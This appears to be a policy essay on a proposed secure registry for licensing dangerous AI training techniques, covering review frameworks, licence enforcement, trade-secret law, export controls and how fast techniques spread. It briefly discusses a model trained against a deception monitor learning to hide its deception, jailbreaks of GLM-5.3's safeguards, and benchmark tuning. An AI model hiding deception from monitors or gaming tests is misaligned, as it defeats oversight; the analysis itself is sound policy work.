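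The order makes cooperation voluntary, so the official may have been right about the formal rules. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market, and a company in that position may treat a request as a requirement. The Center for American Progress argues that this makes the system voluntary in name only.

The framework that the June order called for is even harder to assess. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was complete but would not say what it contained, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to invited companies the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' September report *Scoop* (2026). Public knowledge of its contents therefore comes from people speaking anonymously, partly from memory.

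An earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but that it defines neither term. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, and employees would have limited access. It was unclear who the trusted partners would be, or whether they could include foreign governments. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the framework exempts open models, but that officials told companies they were considering extending it to open-weight ones. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

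### What carries over from models to innovations

These disputes were about using a model, the easiest kind of access to revoke. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from its customers, but an engineer who has read B will still know it after losing access. A list of 100 organisations may therefore be reasonable for Mythos 5 but far too long for B.

The 30-day review doesn't transfer well either, because its start date is counted back from a release. A company can use A internally for a year without releasing anything, so a registry would have to start its review when the owner deposits the recipe. The registry also couldn't stop the owner's staff from using the recipe during the review, since they already know it.

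The exemption for open models would be a serious gap in a registry's rules. An open-weight model might seem harmless when released and become dangerous a year later, when somebody applies B to it. By then, there would be no pending release for the government to review.

The dispute over who may grant access does apply to registries. In April the companies decided alone, and by July officials had at least some influence over the lists, although no law had given them a formal veto. Officials could gain similar influence over who can read a registry. Its founding rules should specify who may add or remove readers, and should require the registry to record any government request to add or remove one.

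### Objections to a closed list

Smaller firms worry that companies consulted about the rules will shape them to their own advantage. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the August framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. Semafor reported concern that firms left out of the briefing might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

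A registry could entrench large companies even more than the American framework. A firm outside that framework lacks information about a review, but a firm that couldn't license A would pay three times as much as its competitors for the same training. The registry could reduce this problem by offering A on published terms to anyone who meets the security standard, and by letting firms pay in money instead of contributing innovations. Large companies would still find the security standard easier to afford.

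Keeping the criteria for entry secret is harder to justify than keeping the entries secret. Forlini quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. One of Axios' sources said the government's definition of a new frontier model amounted to telling companies they would know when they were making one. There is a reasonable case for hiding the exact test, because a developer who knew it could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify hiding who may apply, who decides, or what they take into account.

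Secret decisions also make political favours easier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy group, imagines a president secretly giving one party early access to new models before an election, or holding back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. It doesn't claim that either has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The worry extends beyond the left, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

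A registry could guard against favouritism by having several people make each decision and declare their financial interests, and by publishing the names of the organisations that have access. For B, it should publish those names only after a delay and never name individual readers, because a spy would find the list useful.

Nolan reports that open-weight developers, who are exempt from the American framework, might catch up faster because they face fewer obstacles, or might lose customers to closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Exclusion from a registry would offer no similar benefit, and would deprive them of C and of the chance to test their models against B before release. The main objection to admitting them is that one of them might publish a model improved with B, but the registry can prevent this by giving them test results instead of weights.

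Evaluators face a different restriction, on what they may say afterwards. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said the companies feared evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Possible safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

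The companies' fear is reasonable, since an evaluator who reads A at one company could easily mention it at another. But information about a model's risks can overlap with trade secrets, so a company could remove an embarrassing finding and claim to be protecting its property. A registry could let evaluators publish their conclusions but not the method. For example, they could write "B removes most safeguards from the open-weight models we tested", which gives the public the information it needs without explaining how B works. If the owner wanted to cut more than the method, a neutral reviewer could decide within a fixed time whether to allow it, and the published version could show where the cuts were. Publishing the conclusion would still reveal that something like B is possible. The owner may dislike that, but people who rely on open-weight models have a strong claim to know it.

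### Refusals and appeals

The June order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that the American government leaves off a list of trusted partners cannot use the order to challenge its exclusion, though other laws may help. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and court review when the government restricts a model. A registry's own rules could give applicants similar protection.

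Suppose that a small firm applies to read B and the registry refuses. A useful refusal would state which published rule the firm failed to meet, the facts behind the decision, and what would change it, so that the firm could correct the problem or dispute the decision. Citing only "security concerns" would not allow either. The registry might explain, for example, that the firm's reading room has an internet connection, which the rules forbid, and that the firm can apply again after removing it. Until then, the firm could use B as a service.

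Sometimes the reason for excluding a firm has to stay secret, for example if an intelligence agency suspects one of its engineers. Courts in several countries deal with such evidence by appointing a security-cleared lawyer, who sees it and argues for the excluded party. A registry could do the same. This isn't entirely fair, because the lawyer usually can't ask the engineer about the accusation, but it is better than having nobody test the evidence.

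An appeal should go to people who took no part in the original decision, can read the sealed entry, and have the power to overturn the result. They also have to be quick. If the decision takes 30 days and the appeal another 30, a firm that wins access to A has lost two of its thirteen months. An appeal as slow as many lawsuits would end after the recipe had lost its value.

For B, the registry can correct a wrongful refusal by granting access later, but it cannot undo a wrongful grant. The owner and any government with a veto should therefore have a short period, perhaps two weeks, to object before a new reader opens the file. For C, the registry should admit an applicant unless someone shows that access would help somebody evade the technique.

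An appeal is no use to someone who doesn't know the entry exists. If the registry leaves B out of its catalogue, open-weight developers won't know to ask for a test. An outside reviewer could go through the hidden entries every few months and decide who needs to hear about each one. That reviewer would know about every hidden entry, so they would be an obvious target for spies.

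## What a licence would permit, and how it could be enforced

A firm that the registry admits may still need two permissions. A use licence comes from the innovation's owner and sets the terms on which others may use it. A state licence comes from a government and lifts a legal restriction on holding, exporting or using it. Suppose an American company licenses A, the recipe that cuts training compute threefold, to a firm in Singapore. If American export law restricts the recipe, the company also needs a state licence to send it. That state licence does not entitle the Singaporean firm to use A without the owner's agreement.

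The owner may need a government licence even if A never leaves the building. American export rules generally treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, with an exception for permanent residents. If a visiting engineer from Singapore opens the file in the registry's reading room in California, that could count as an export to Singapore.

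### What the owner can license

Nobody owns an idea as such, so the owner of A can license only the rights that come from a patent, a trade secret or a contract.

A patent lets its owner stop everyone else from using an invention, usually until twenty years after filing, even if they discovered it independently. In return, the owner has to publish the invention. American law requires a description detailed enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it (Nestor, 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). *Every Patent Is a Spy Report* (Keller, 2026) describes patent filings as the world's largest open-source intelligence database.

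Applying for a patent on B, the cheap post-training method for open-weight models, would therefore cause the leak that the registry is meant to prevent. Publication matters less for A, because patent offices normally publish applications eighteen months after filing, about five months after A's advantage would have run out. But A leaves almost no trace in a finished model, so its owner would rarely know whom to sue. American courts also reject patents on abstract ideas, which rules out some mathematical methods.

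A trade secret needs no filing and lasts as long as the information stays secret. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. The law gives the owner a claim against thieves and people who break a confidence, but not against a rival who finds the same method independently. Nestor gives an example of independent rediscovery, in which scientists looking for a way to detect nuclear tests found the fast Fourier transform, a signal-processing algorithm that Carl Friedrich Gauss had already found in the early nineteenth century.

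A contract can forbid almost anything, but it binds only the people who agree to it. If a licensee's engineer posts A online, a stranger who downloads it has not agreed to the contract. Trade-secret law can reach people who knew, or should have known, that someone took the information wrongfully, but this protection usually ends once everybody can read A.

A and B would probably need a confidentiality contract backed by trade-secret law. Every reader should sign one before opening a file, because careless sharing can weaken the owner's legal claim even if nothing leaks.

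### Selling a secret

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic problem with selling information. A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

Suppose a training run costs $300 million without A and $100 million with it. If A works, a licence is worth up to $200 million to a firm planning one run. A firm that thinks the claim has only a 25 per cent chance of being true would pay at most $50 million, and an owner who knows that A works might refuse to sell at that price. The owner could prove the claim by opening the file, but the firm's engineers would learn the method before the firm had paid for it.

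The usual solution is for the buyer to sign a confidentiality agreement before looking. Many buyers are reluctant to sign, because the owner might later accuse them of copying if they are already working on something similar. A registry could reduce this worry by letting the buyer first file a hash of their own research. In a dispute, the buyer could use the hash to prove what they had on that date.

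A trial is much better than a catalogue description, which doesn't solve the paradox because the owner can exaggerate. Inside a secure enclave, the registry could train one small model with A and another without it, then tell the buyer how much compute A saved. Alternatively, a trusted evaluator could read the recipe and vouch for it. A third party could hold the buyer's money in escrow until the agreed result appears.

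Small trials may not predict the results of a large training run, so the contract could make part of the payment due after the trial and the rest after a successful full-scale run. For B, an application service largely avoids the paradox because the customer pays for an improved model and never sees the recipe.

### A draft licence for A

The table gives possible terms for A. The amounts are invented.

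| Term | Draft wording | Could anyone detect a breach? | Would ending the licence undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Train language models for the licensee's own products, in two named data centres | Partly, from computing logs | No, the trained models would remain |
| Onward transfer | None, even to contractors; this includes altered recipes that keep the features responsible for the saving | Rarely | No |
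| Minimum security | RAND's insight security level 3 or better | Yes, by inspection | No, but it would limit further exposure |
| Audit | Two inspections a year, one unannounced, with logs of every large training run | Yes, if the licensee refuses; no, if it hides a run well | No, the missed checks are lost |
| Incident reporting | Tell the registry within 72 hours of suspecting a leak | Only if the leak comes to light in another way | No |
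| Payment | $20 million at signing, then a tenth of the saving on each run | Yes, if the auditor can see every run | Mostly, since a court can order payment |
| Termination | Start no new runs with A, and delete every copy | Partly for new runs; nobody can prove that no copy survives | It would end access through the registry's own systems |

Licence terms on payments and the security of premises are the easiest to enforce. An auditor can visit a reading room and inspect its locks, but cannot check whether an engineer later describes what they read there to a friend.

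To check permitted use, the auditor could compare the computing power used to train a model with the model's abilities. If a firm reports a training run of 10²⁵ operations and the model performs like one trained with 3 × 10²⁵, the firm may have used A without permission, or it may have found a similar saving independently, which trade-secret law allows. The result would justify asking to see the training code, but would not prove a breach.

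Penalties have to be high enough to make up for undetected breaches. On the $300 million run, A saves $200 million, so the licensee owes the owner $20 million. If auditors catch one hidden run in four, hiding a run is profitable unless the penalty exceeds $80 million. If a licensee could sell the recipe for A for $100 million with a 5 per cent chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion. Most firms couldn't pay this, and American courts may refuse to enforce a penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the loss. The registry would do better to limit who reads A than to rely on huge penalties.

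Reporting a leak should cost the licensee much less than hiding one. If a hidden leak has a 20 per cent chance of being discovered and a reported one costs the licensee $10 million, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $50 million. Otherwise a licensee who cares only about money will stay silent. The registry needs prompt reports because it may still be able to warn other owners or fix the security flaw.

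The parties should also agree in advance what will happen to models already trained with A when the licence ends. Withdrawing them would hurt customers who did nothing wrong, and replacing one without A would cost $300 million. A fair compromise might let the licensee keep the models it trained before a breach, but make it pay the owner the full saving on any trained afterwards. Courts in trade-secret cases sometimes ban a wrongdoer from using the information for as long as the head start would have lasted, which for A would be about thirteen months.

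B and C need different terms. A licensee of B should promise not to publish the improved weights. Open-weight developers can't make that promise, which is another reason to give them only test results. The licence for C, the monitoring technique, could be free, but it should forbid developers from training a model against the monitor. A model rewarded for not setting off C might learn to hide its deception better instead of stopping it. Only someone with access to the training code could detect that a developer had broken this term.

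### What prosecution achieved in the Ding case

If someone breaks a contract, the owner can sue, and in serious cases a government can prosecute. The best-known AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), trial evidence showed that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

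The material described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips so they work as one training system. Chips fall outside the definition of an AI innovation, but some of the software comes close to meeting it.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Trade-secret theft needs no link to a foreign state, so the other seven convictions stood. Each carried a maximum of ten years, but the judge imposed one year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution,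 as Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

This process would have been far too slow for A's owner. If a thief had taken A in May 2022, its thirteen-month advantage would have ended in June 2023, nine months before prosecutors first charged Ding. The conviction also did not make the stolen material secret again. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* pointed out that the material was gone whichever law applied.

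Governments can also act against companies that never signed the owner's contract. In October 2026 the United States used a 2023 law on significant theft of American trade secrets to sanction five Chinese entities linked to Ding, including the investment firm MiraclePlus and the company Ding founded in 2023. The sanctions forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Such sanctions may make stolen secrets less profitable, although a company with enough domestic funding could carry on.

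A registry could make trade secret claims easier to prove. The owner has to show what the secret was and that they took reasonable steps to protect it. A dated hash would prove what the document contained on that date, and the access logs would show who had opened it and under what rules.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

The United States already runs a system that receives descriptions of inventions and seals the ones that officials consider dangerous. It began with temporary powers in the two world wars, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made them permanent.

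The patent office screens each application against a list of sensitive subjects and sends any match to a defence agency or another agency with an interest in the technology. If the head of that agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, as USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains. The office can keep examining the application, but it will not publish it or grant a patent until the order ends.

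A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it repeatedly. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* notes that deliberately breaking one can bring a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The inventor can also lose the patent.

Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, published the patent office's figures.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In effect at the end of the year |
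|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

For 2025, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an unsigned web page evidently updated since its original date, lists 102 new orders, 30 lifted and a total of 6,543. The source is weak, but its numbers are consistent with the official ones for 2024.

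Annual renewal has been a very weak limit. In 2024 officials lifted 40 secrecy orders, equal to about 0.6 per cent of the 6,155 in effect at the start of the year. Some of these inventions may still be dangerous. Inventors also rarely challenge the orders. The patent office expects only about five petitions a year to cancel one, and it forwards each to the relevant defence agency for a decision. A registry that seals an entry should make the order expire unless someone outside the agency that requested it agrees to extend it.

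Nestor also objects that inventors can't tell what might trigger an order, because the current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The last list released in readable form, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Most orders cover work by the government or its contractors, but private inventors received an average of fifteen new orders a year between 2020 and 2024.

The compensation rules are poor too. An agency that doesn't reach a full settlement can pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But an inventor who is barred from showing the invention to customers or investors has trouble proving that they would have paid for it. Sierra IP Law describes a case in which the court accepted that lost financing and licensing could justify a claim, but awarded nothing because the evidence was speculative.

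Orders vary in strictness. The mildest type, which made up 145 of the 356 new orders in 2024, aims to allow the widest use of the technical information while preventing unlawful exports. A registry could likewise limit who may receive A abroad without stopping its owner from using it at home.

The system's biggest gap is that it covers only people who apply for patents. A company that keeps A as a trade secret never sends officials a description. Inventors can also disclose an invention before they file and still get an American patent if they apply in time. Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened this gap. If filing in a voluntary registry could lead to a secrecy order with little compensation, the owners of the most dangerous innovations would have good reason not to file.

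### Releasing samples of microorganisms

Patent law has a precedent for controlled disclosure. An inventor who discovers a useful bacterium often can't describe it well enough for anyone else to recreate it. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 lets the inventor deposit a sample with one of about fifty recognised collections, and every member country's patent office accepts that one deposit. The collection must store the sample for at least thirty years.

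Under the European Patent Convention, the inventor can require that samples go only to independent experts until the patent office grants the patent. Anyone who wants a sample nominates an expert, who promises to use it only for experiments and not to pass it on. The promise also covers any material derived from the sample that keeps the characteristics essential to the invention.

Several parts of this system would suit a registry: a neutral body holds the deposit, many countries accept it, and an expert can examine it on behalf of someone who is not allowed to. The draft licence for A has a similar rule about derived material, because otherwise a licensee could change one setting and call the result a new recipe.

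The comparison has one important limit. If an expert leaks a bacterium, the owner may still get a patent and stop others from using it, but the owner of a leaked secret recipe has no such protection.

### Pools, forced licences and competition law

In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, usually through one administrator. The pool for the MPEG-2 video standard, which American antitrust officials reviewed in 1997, let manufacturers license many patents at once instead of negotiating with each owner. An independent expert checked that each patent was essential to the standard. The pool offered its licence on equal terms, and owners could still license their own patents separately.

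A pool can lower prices when buyers need several innovations together. Suppose two recipes work only as a pair. Twelve firms would use them if they were free, and one firm drops out for every $1 million added to their combined price. Two owners who set their prices separately would each charge $4 million, so four firms would buy the pair for $8 million and the owners would earn $32 million in total. If the owners sold the pair together, their best price would be $6 million, six firms would buy, and they would earn $36 million. They earn more together because an owner who sets a price alone ignores the sales the other loses when that price rises.

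If either recipe does the whole job, pooling has the opposite effect. Competing owners would undercut each other until the price was close to zero, whereas a pool could still charge $6 million. Competition authorities therefore tend to accept pools of complementary patents and distrust pools of substitutes. Because the recipes are secret, a registry could not expect customers to know which kind of pool they were buying from, so an evaluator who had read both recipes would have to decide.

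Patent pools can also discourage new work. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser, 2010) found that patenting fell while the American sewing-machine pool operated, from 1856 to 1877.

Bringing rivals together creates competition-law problems even without a pool. If five leading developers could see each other's catalogue entries, training costs and release plans, they could more easily coordinate prices. Competitors who agree on prices or divide up customers generally break the law in America and Europe. Jointly excluding a particular rival can also be illegal. Safety may justify strict entry rules, but it would not excuse using them to protect members' profits.

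The audit term in A's licence would make this worse if the owner did the auditing, because the owner is probably one of the licensee's competitors. An independent auditor should see the logs and tell the owner only how much the licensee owes. Owners may also ask licensees to hand over their improvements to A. If the owner has exclusive rights to them, licensees have little reason to improve it, so a shared right would be better.

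If an owner refuses to grant a licence, international trade rules allow a government to issue a compulsory one, which lets somebody use a patent without the owner's consent. The applicant normally has to seek an ordinary licence first, except in an emergency, and the owner receives payment. This works reasonably well when the published patent contains everything the user needs. If the user also needs something the owner has kept secret, the government has to make the owner explain it.

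The European Commission tried something similar in 2004, when it ordered Microsoft to disclose secret information that rivals needed to make their server software work well with Windows. According to the Commission, Microsoft did not comply fully until October 2007. A forced licence that took this long would be useless for A. It might be worthwhile for C if the owner refused to share the method and it was still hard to find independently.

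### Export licences

Export licences are the state licences most likely to affect a registry soon. Export controls cover information as well as goods, but American rules generally exclude published technology. They also don't count sending or storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout and it isn't stored in certain countries. A registry could therefore keep an encrypted copy of A in an allied country, and would probably need a state licence only when the custodians released the key.

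In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule banning the export of closed model weights to American adversaries and limiting chip exports to most of the world (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The rule would have done little for the registry's examples, because it covered weights but not the methods for producing them. In June 2026 the department restricted two named models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

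China proposed broader controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would require permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

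Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The registrations could give officials a partial record of which techniques leave the country and who receives them, but would not cover techniques that a company uses only within China.

Treating a service more leniently than a transfer makes sense for B, but the open-source exemption is more troubling. Governments have little to gain from licensing the export of a recipe that anyone can already download, and controls on published research would slow much harmless work. But a company that needed permission to send B to one foreign customer might find it easier to publish B to everyone. A state licence for entries like B would therefore have to cover first publication as well as export. In the United States,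 that would raise the same constitutional objection that Nestor makes to secrecy orders, because the government would be restraining speech in advance.

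## How innovations spread today, and how much one is worth

Licensing is only one of the ways a technique can reach new users. Companies also publish techniques, engineers take them to new jobs, and thieves steal them. Developers release models that carry a technique's effects, competitors train models on another model's answers, and other researchers find the same method independently. The baseline for judging a registry is how fast techniques spread without it. If every large developer would have A, the recipe that cuts training compute threefold, within a year anyway, a licence can affect only what happens during that year.

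### Publication, staff moves and theft

Many of the field's basic techniques have spread through published papers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 training techniques used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them. DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 techniques on its model's list, and even that share is probably too high, because companies tend to cite their own work. However, a list built from papers can't show how much closed companies keep secret.

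In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that secret techniques often amount to a few sentences and frequently move between companies, and countries, with researchers who change jobs. Toner runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. There seems to be no good count of how often techniques spread this way.

RAND lists several attack methods that thieves can use, and Toner described two recent thefts. In 2023 someone got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. The OpenAI theft is closer to the loss of an innovation, because data alone doesn't count as one.

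Releasing a model's weights spreads its abilities further than the methods used to build it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the recipe for its training data, so few people could repeat the training even though anyone can run and adapt the models.

### Copying a model's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also spreads abilities more than methods. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its model Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

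The campaigns mainly targeted coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers, both of which could be used to train another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The developers reached Claude through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers, which made them harder to spot.

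Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three developers by matching internet addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, and other companies supported the attribution in some cases. This account is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with the three developers and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

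The figures also count the developers' queries and don't measure how much their models improved. Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Toner agreed that the evidence of distillation was strong, but thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason that Chinese companies can follow American ones so quickly. Distillation can replace some steps in training, but it can't be used to steal a whole model.

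A rough calculation supports the more cautious view. If we assume an average of 1,000 tokens per answer, 16 million answers would come to 16 billion tokens, well under one per cent of the multi-trillion-word collections on which developers train frontier models. That is far too little to replace the main training run, but it is a lot for post-training, where a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour considerably.

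Distillation is a minor threat to A because A leaves almost no trace in a finished model. B, the cheap post-training method for open-weight models, is more vulnerable, because a customer can copy some of the improvement by training another model on the improved model's answers.

### What it costs to find a technique again

Independent rediscovery is hard to observe, because two companies with the same secret don't tell each other. The computing power it requires gives some indication of how many others could do it. For each of the 36 techniques, Barnett separately added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

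The 36 techniques often took very little computing to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a machine with eight chips, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates for training DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model with the same architecture. A quarter of the techniques needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model, though some of these did need many chips for a short time. About half of the 36 could have been developed with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips.

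Among techniques that needed substantial computing, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, the median technique in 2028 will need hardware equal to about a thousand H100s.

These numbers measure only what published papers used. They leave out failed experiments, much of the later checking that a technique still helps in a large model, post-training methods, and anything closed companies kept secret. Finding the idea behind A might therefore take little computing, while confirming that it saves two thirds of the compute at full scale would take far more. Barnett suggests that post-training techniques may need less computing to develop, in which case many more groups could find B.

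### Seeing the leading solution

Rediscovery is also easier for people who can see what others have done. Yin and Wang (2026) model this mathematically in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*. They treat a solution as a set of components, each with a score. An innovator can either start again with new random scores for every component, or take the best solution so far and change one component until it improves. The second method produces most of the progress in the model, but it works only for someone who can see the best solution. They therefore predicted that new records would come faster where everybody can see the leading entry.

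They tested this on a series of programming contests. In the early contests, entrants could see each other's solutions throughout, while in later ones they couldn't see them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as closed ones.

The model also predicts that in a closed contest, the record holder's chance of improving on the record with the next attempt will fall roughly as 1/ln *n*, where *n* is the number of attempts so far, while everyone else's will fall roughly as 1/*n*. Between the hundredth attempt and the ten-thousandth, the holder's chance would halve and the others' would fall a hundredfold. Data from closed data-science contests showed a similar divergence.

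The 2.3-fold difference is measured, but Yin and Wang apply it to AI companies by analogy, as a prediction. A contestant can copy the winning code and test a change with little compute, whereas an engineer who reads A needs a cluster to test an improvement to it. Still, the comparison suggests that secrecy gives A's owner more than the original saving, because the owner can keep refining the recipe while rivals who haven't seen it have to find something better starting from a worse one.

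### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones reflects all these routes, together with rising spending on chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the same score on a general index as a closed model released 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using another index, put the average gap at four months for January to May 2026.

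The gap seems to be somewhat wider for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, that far behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. But the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 lagged less in hacking than overall. When it came out in June 2026, it matched a four-month-old closed model in hacking and a six-month-old one in general ability.

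A gap of a few months can give defenders enough time to prepare, but it closes. About five months after Anthropic announced its restricted release of Mythos, anyone could download GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this model could also build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests.

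Estimates of how far open models lag behind depend on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. This may be because some developers tune their models to the public tests. The gap also depends on the scale. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, proved that on any score with a maximum, such as 100 per cent, a developer with slowly growing compute eventually catches up with one whose compute grows faster. On a scale without a maximum, the gap can last forever. Nearly equal scores can also hide a large difference in reliability, since a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time fails ten times as often as one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time.

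All these estimates compare released models, so a company's private lead can be longer than the public gap.

### Compute or technique?

The gap doesn't reveal how much of a leader's advantage comes from its methods and how much from its chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted an equation:

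ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here *y* is the score, corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds, which is zero for a score of 50 per cent. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures improvements that the whole field shares. The company term captures whatever one developer does consistently better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

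They found that β was 0.79, so ten times the compute raises a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Using A's threefold saving to build a more capable model instead of a cheaper one would raise the same score to about 59 per cent.

Dividing any other term by β converts it into compute. The period term was 0.692 higher for the last months of the data than for the first, and 10 to the power of 0.692/0.789 is about 7.5. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. Over roughly twenty months, that is a little more than a threefold gain each year. At that rate, A would be worth about eleven months of the field's progress, compared with thirteen under the estimate that RAND cites.

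The differences between companies were larger. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft and Nvidia about 61 times as efficiently. The company term also includes better data, stronger teacher models and good engineering, so the differences aren't all due to innovations that a registry could hold. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage.

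Models from the same company also varied widely, with those at the 90th percentile turning compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. An auditor trying to detect unlicensed use of A from a model's score and compute would have to pick out a threefold difference from this much ordinary variation.

Mertens and colleagues then used the equation to explain two changes. The best score rose from 30.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for GPT-4.5. The compute needed to score at least 15 per cent fell, with Nvidia's Minitron 4B using about a fiftieth as much as Google's Flan UL2.

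| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
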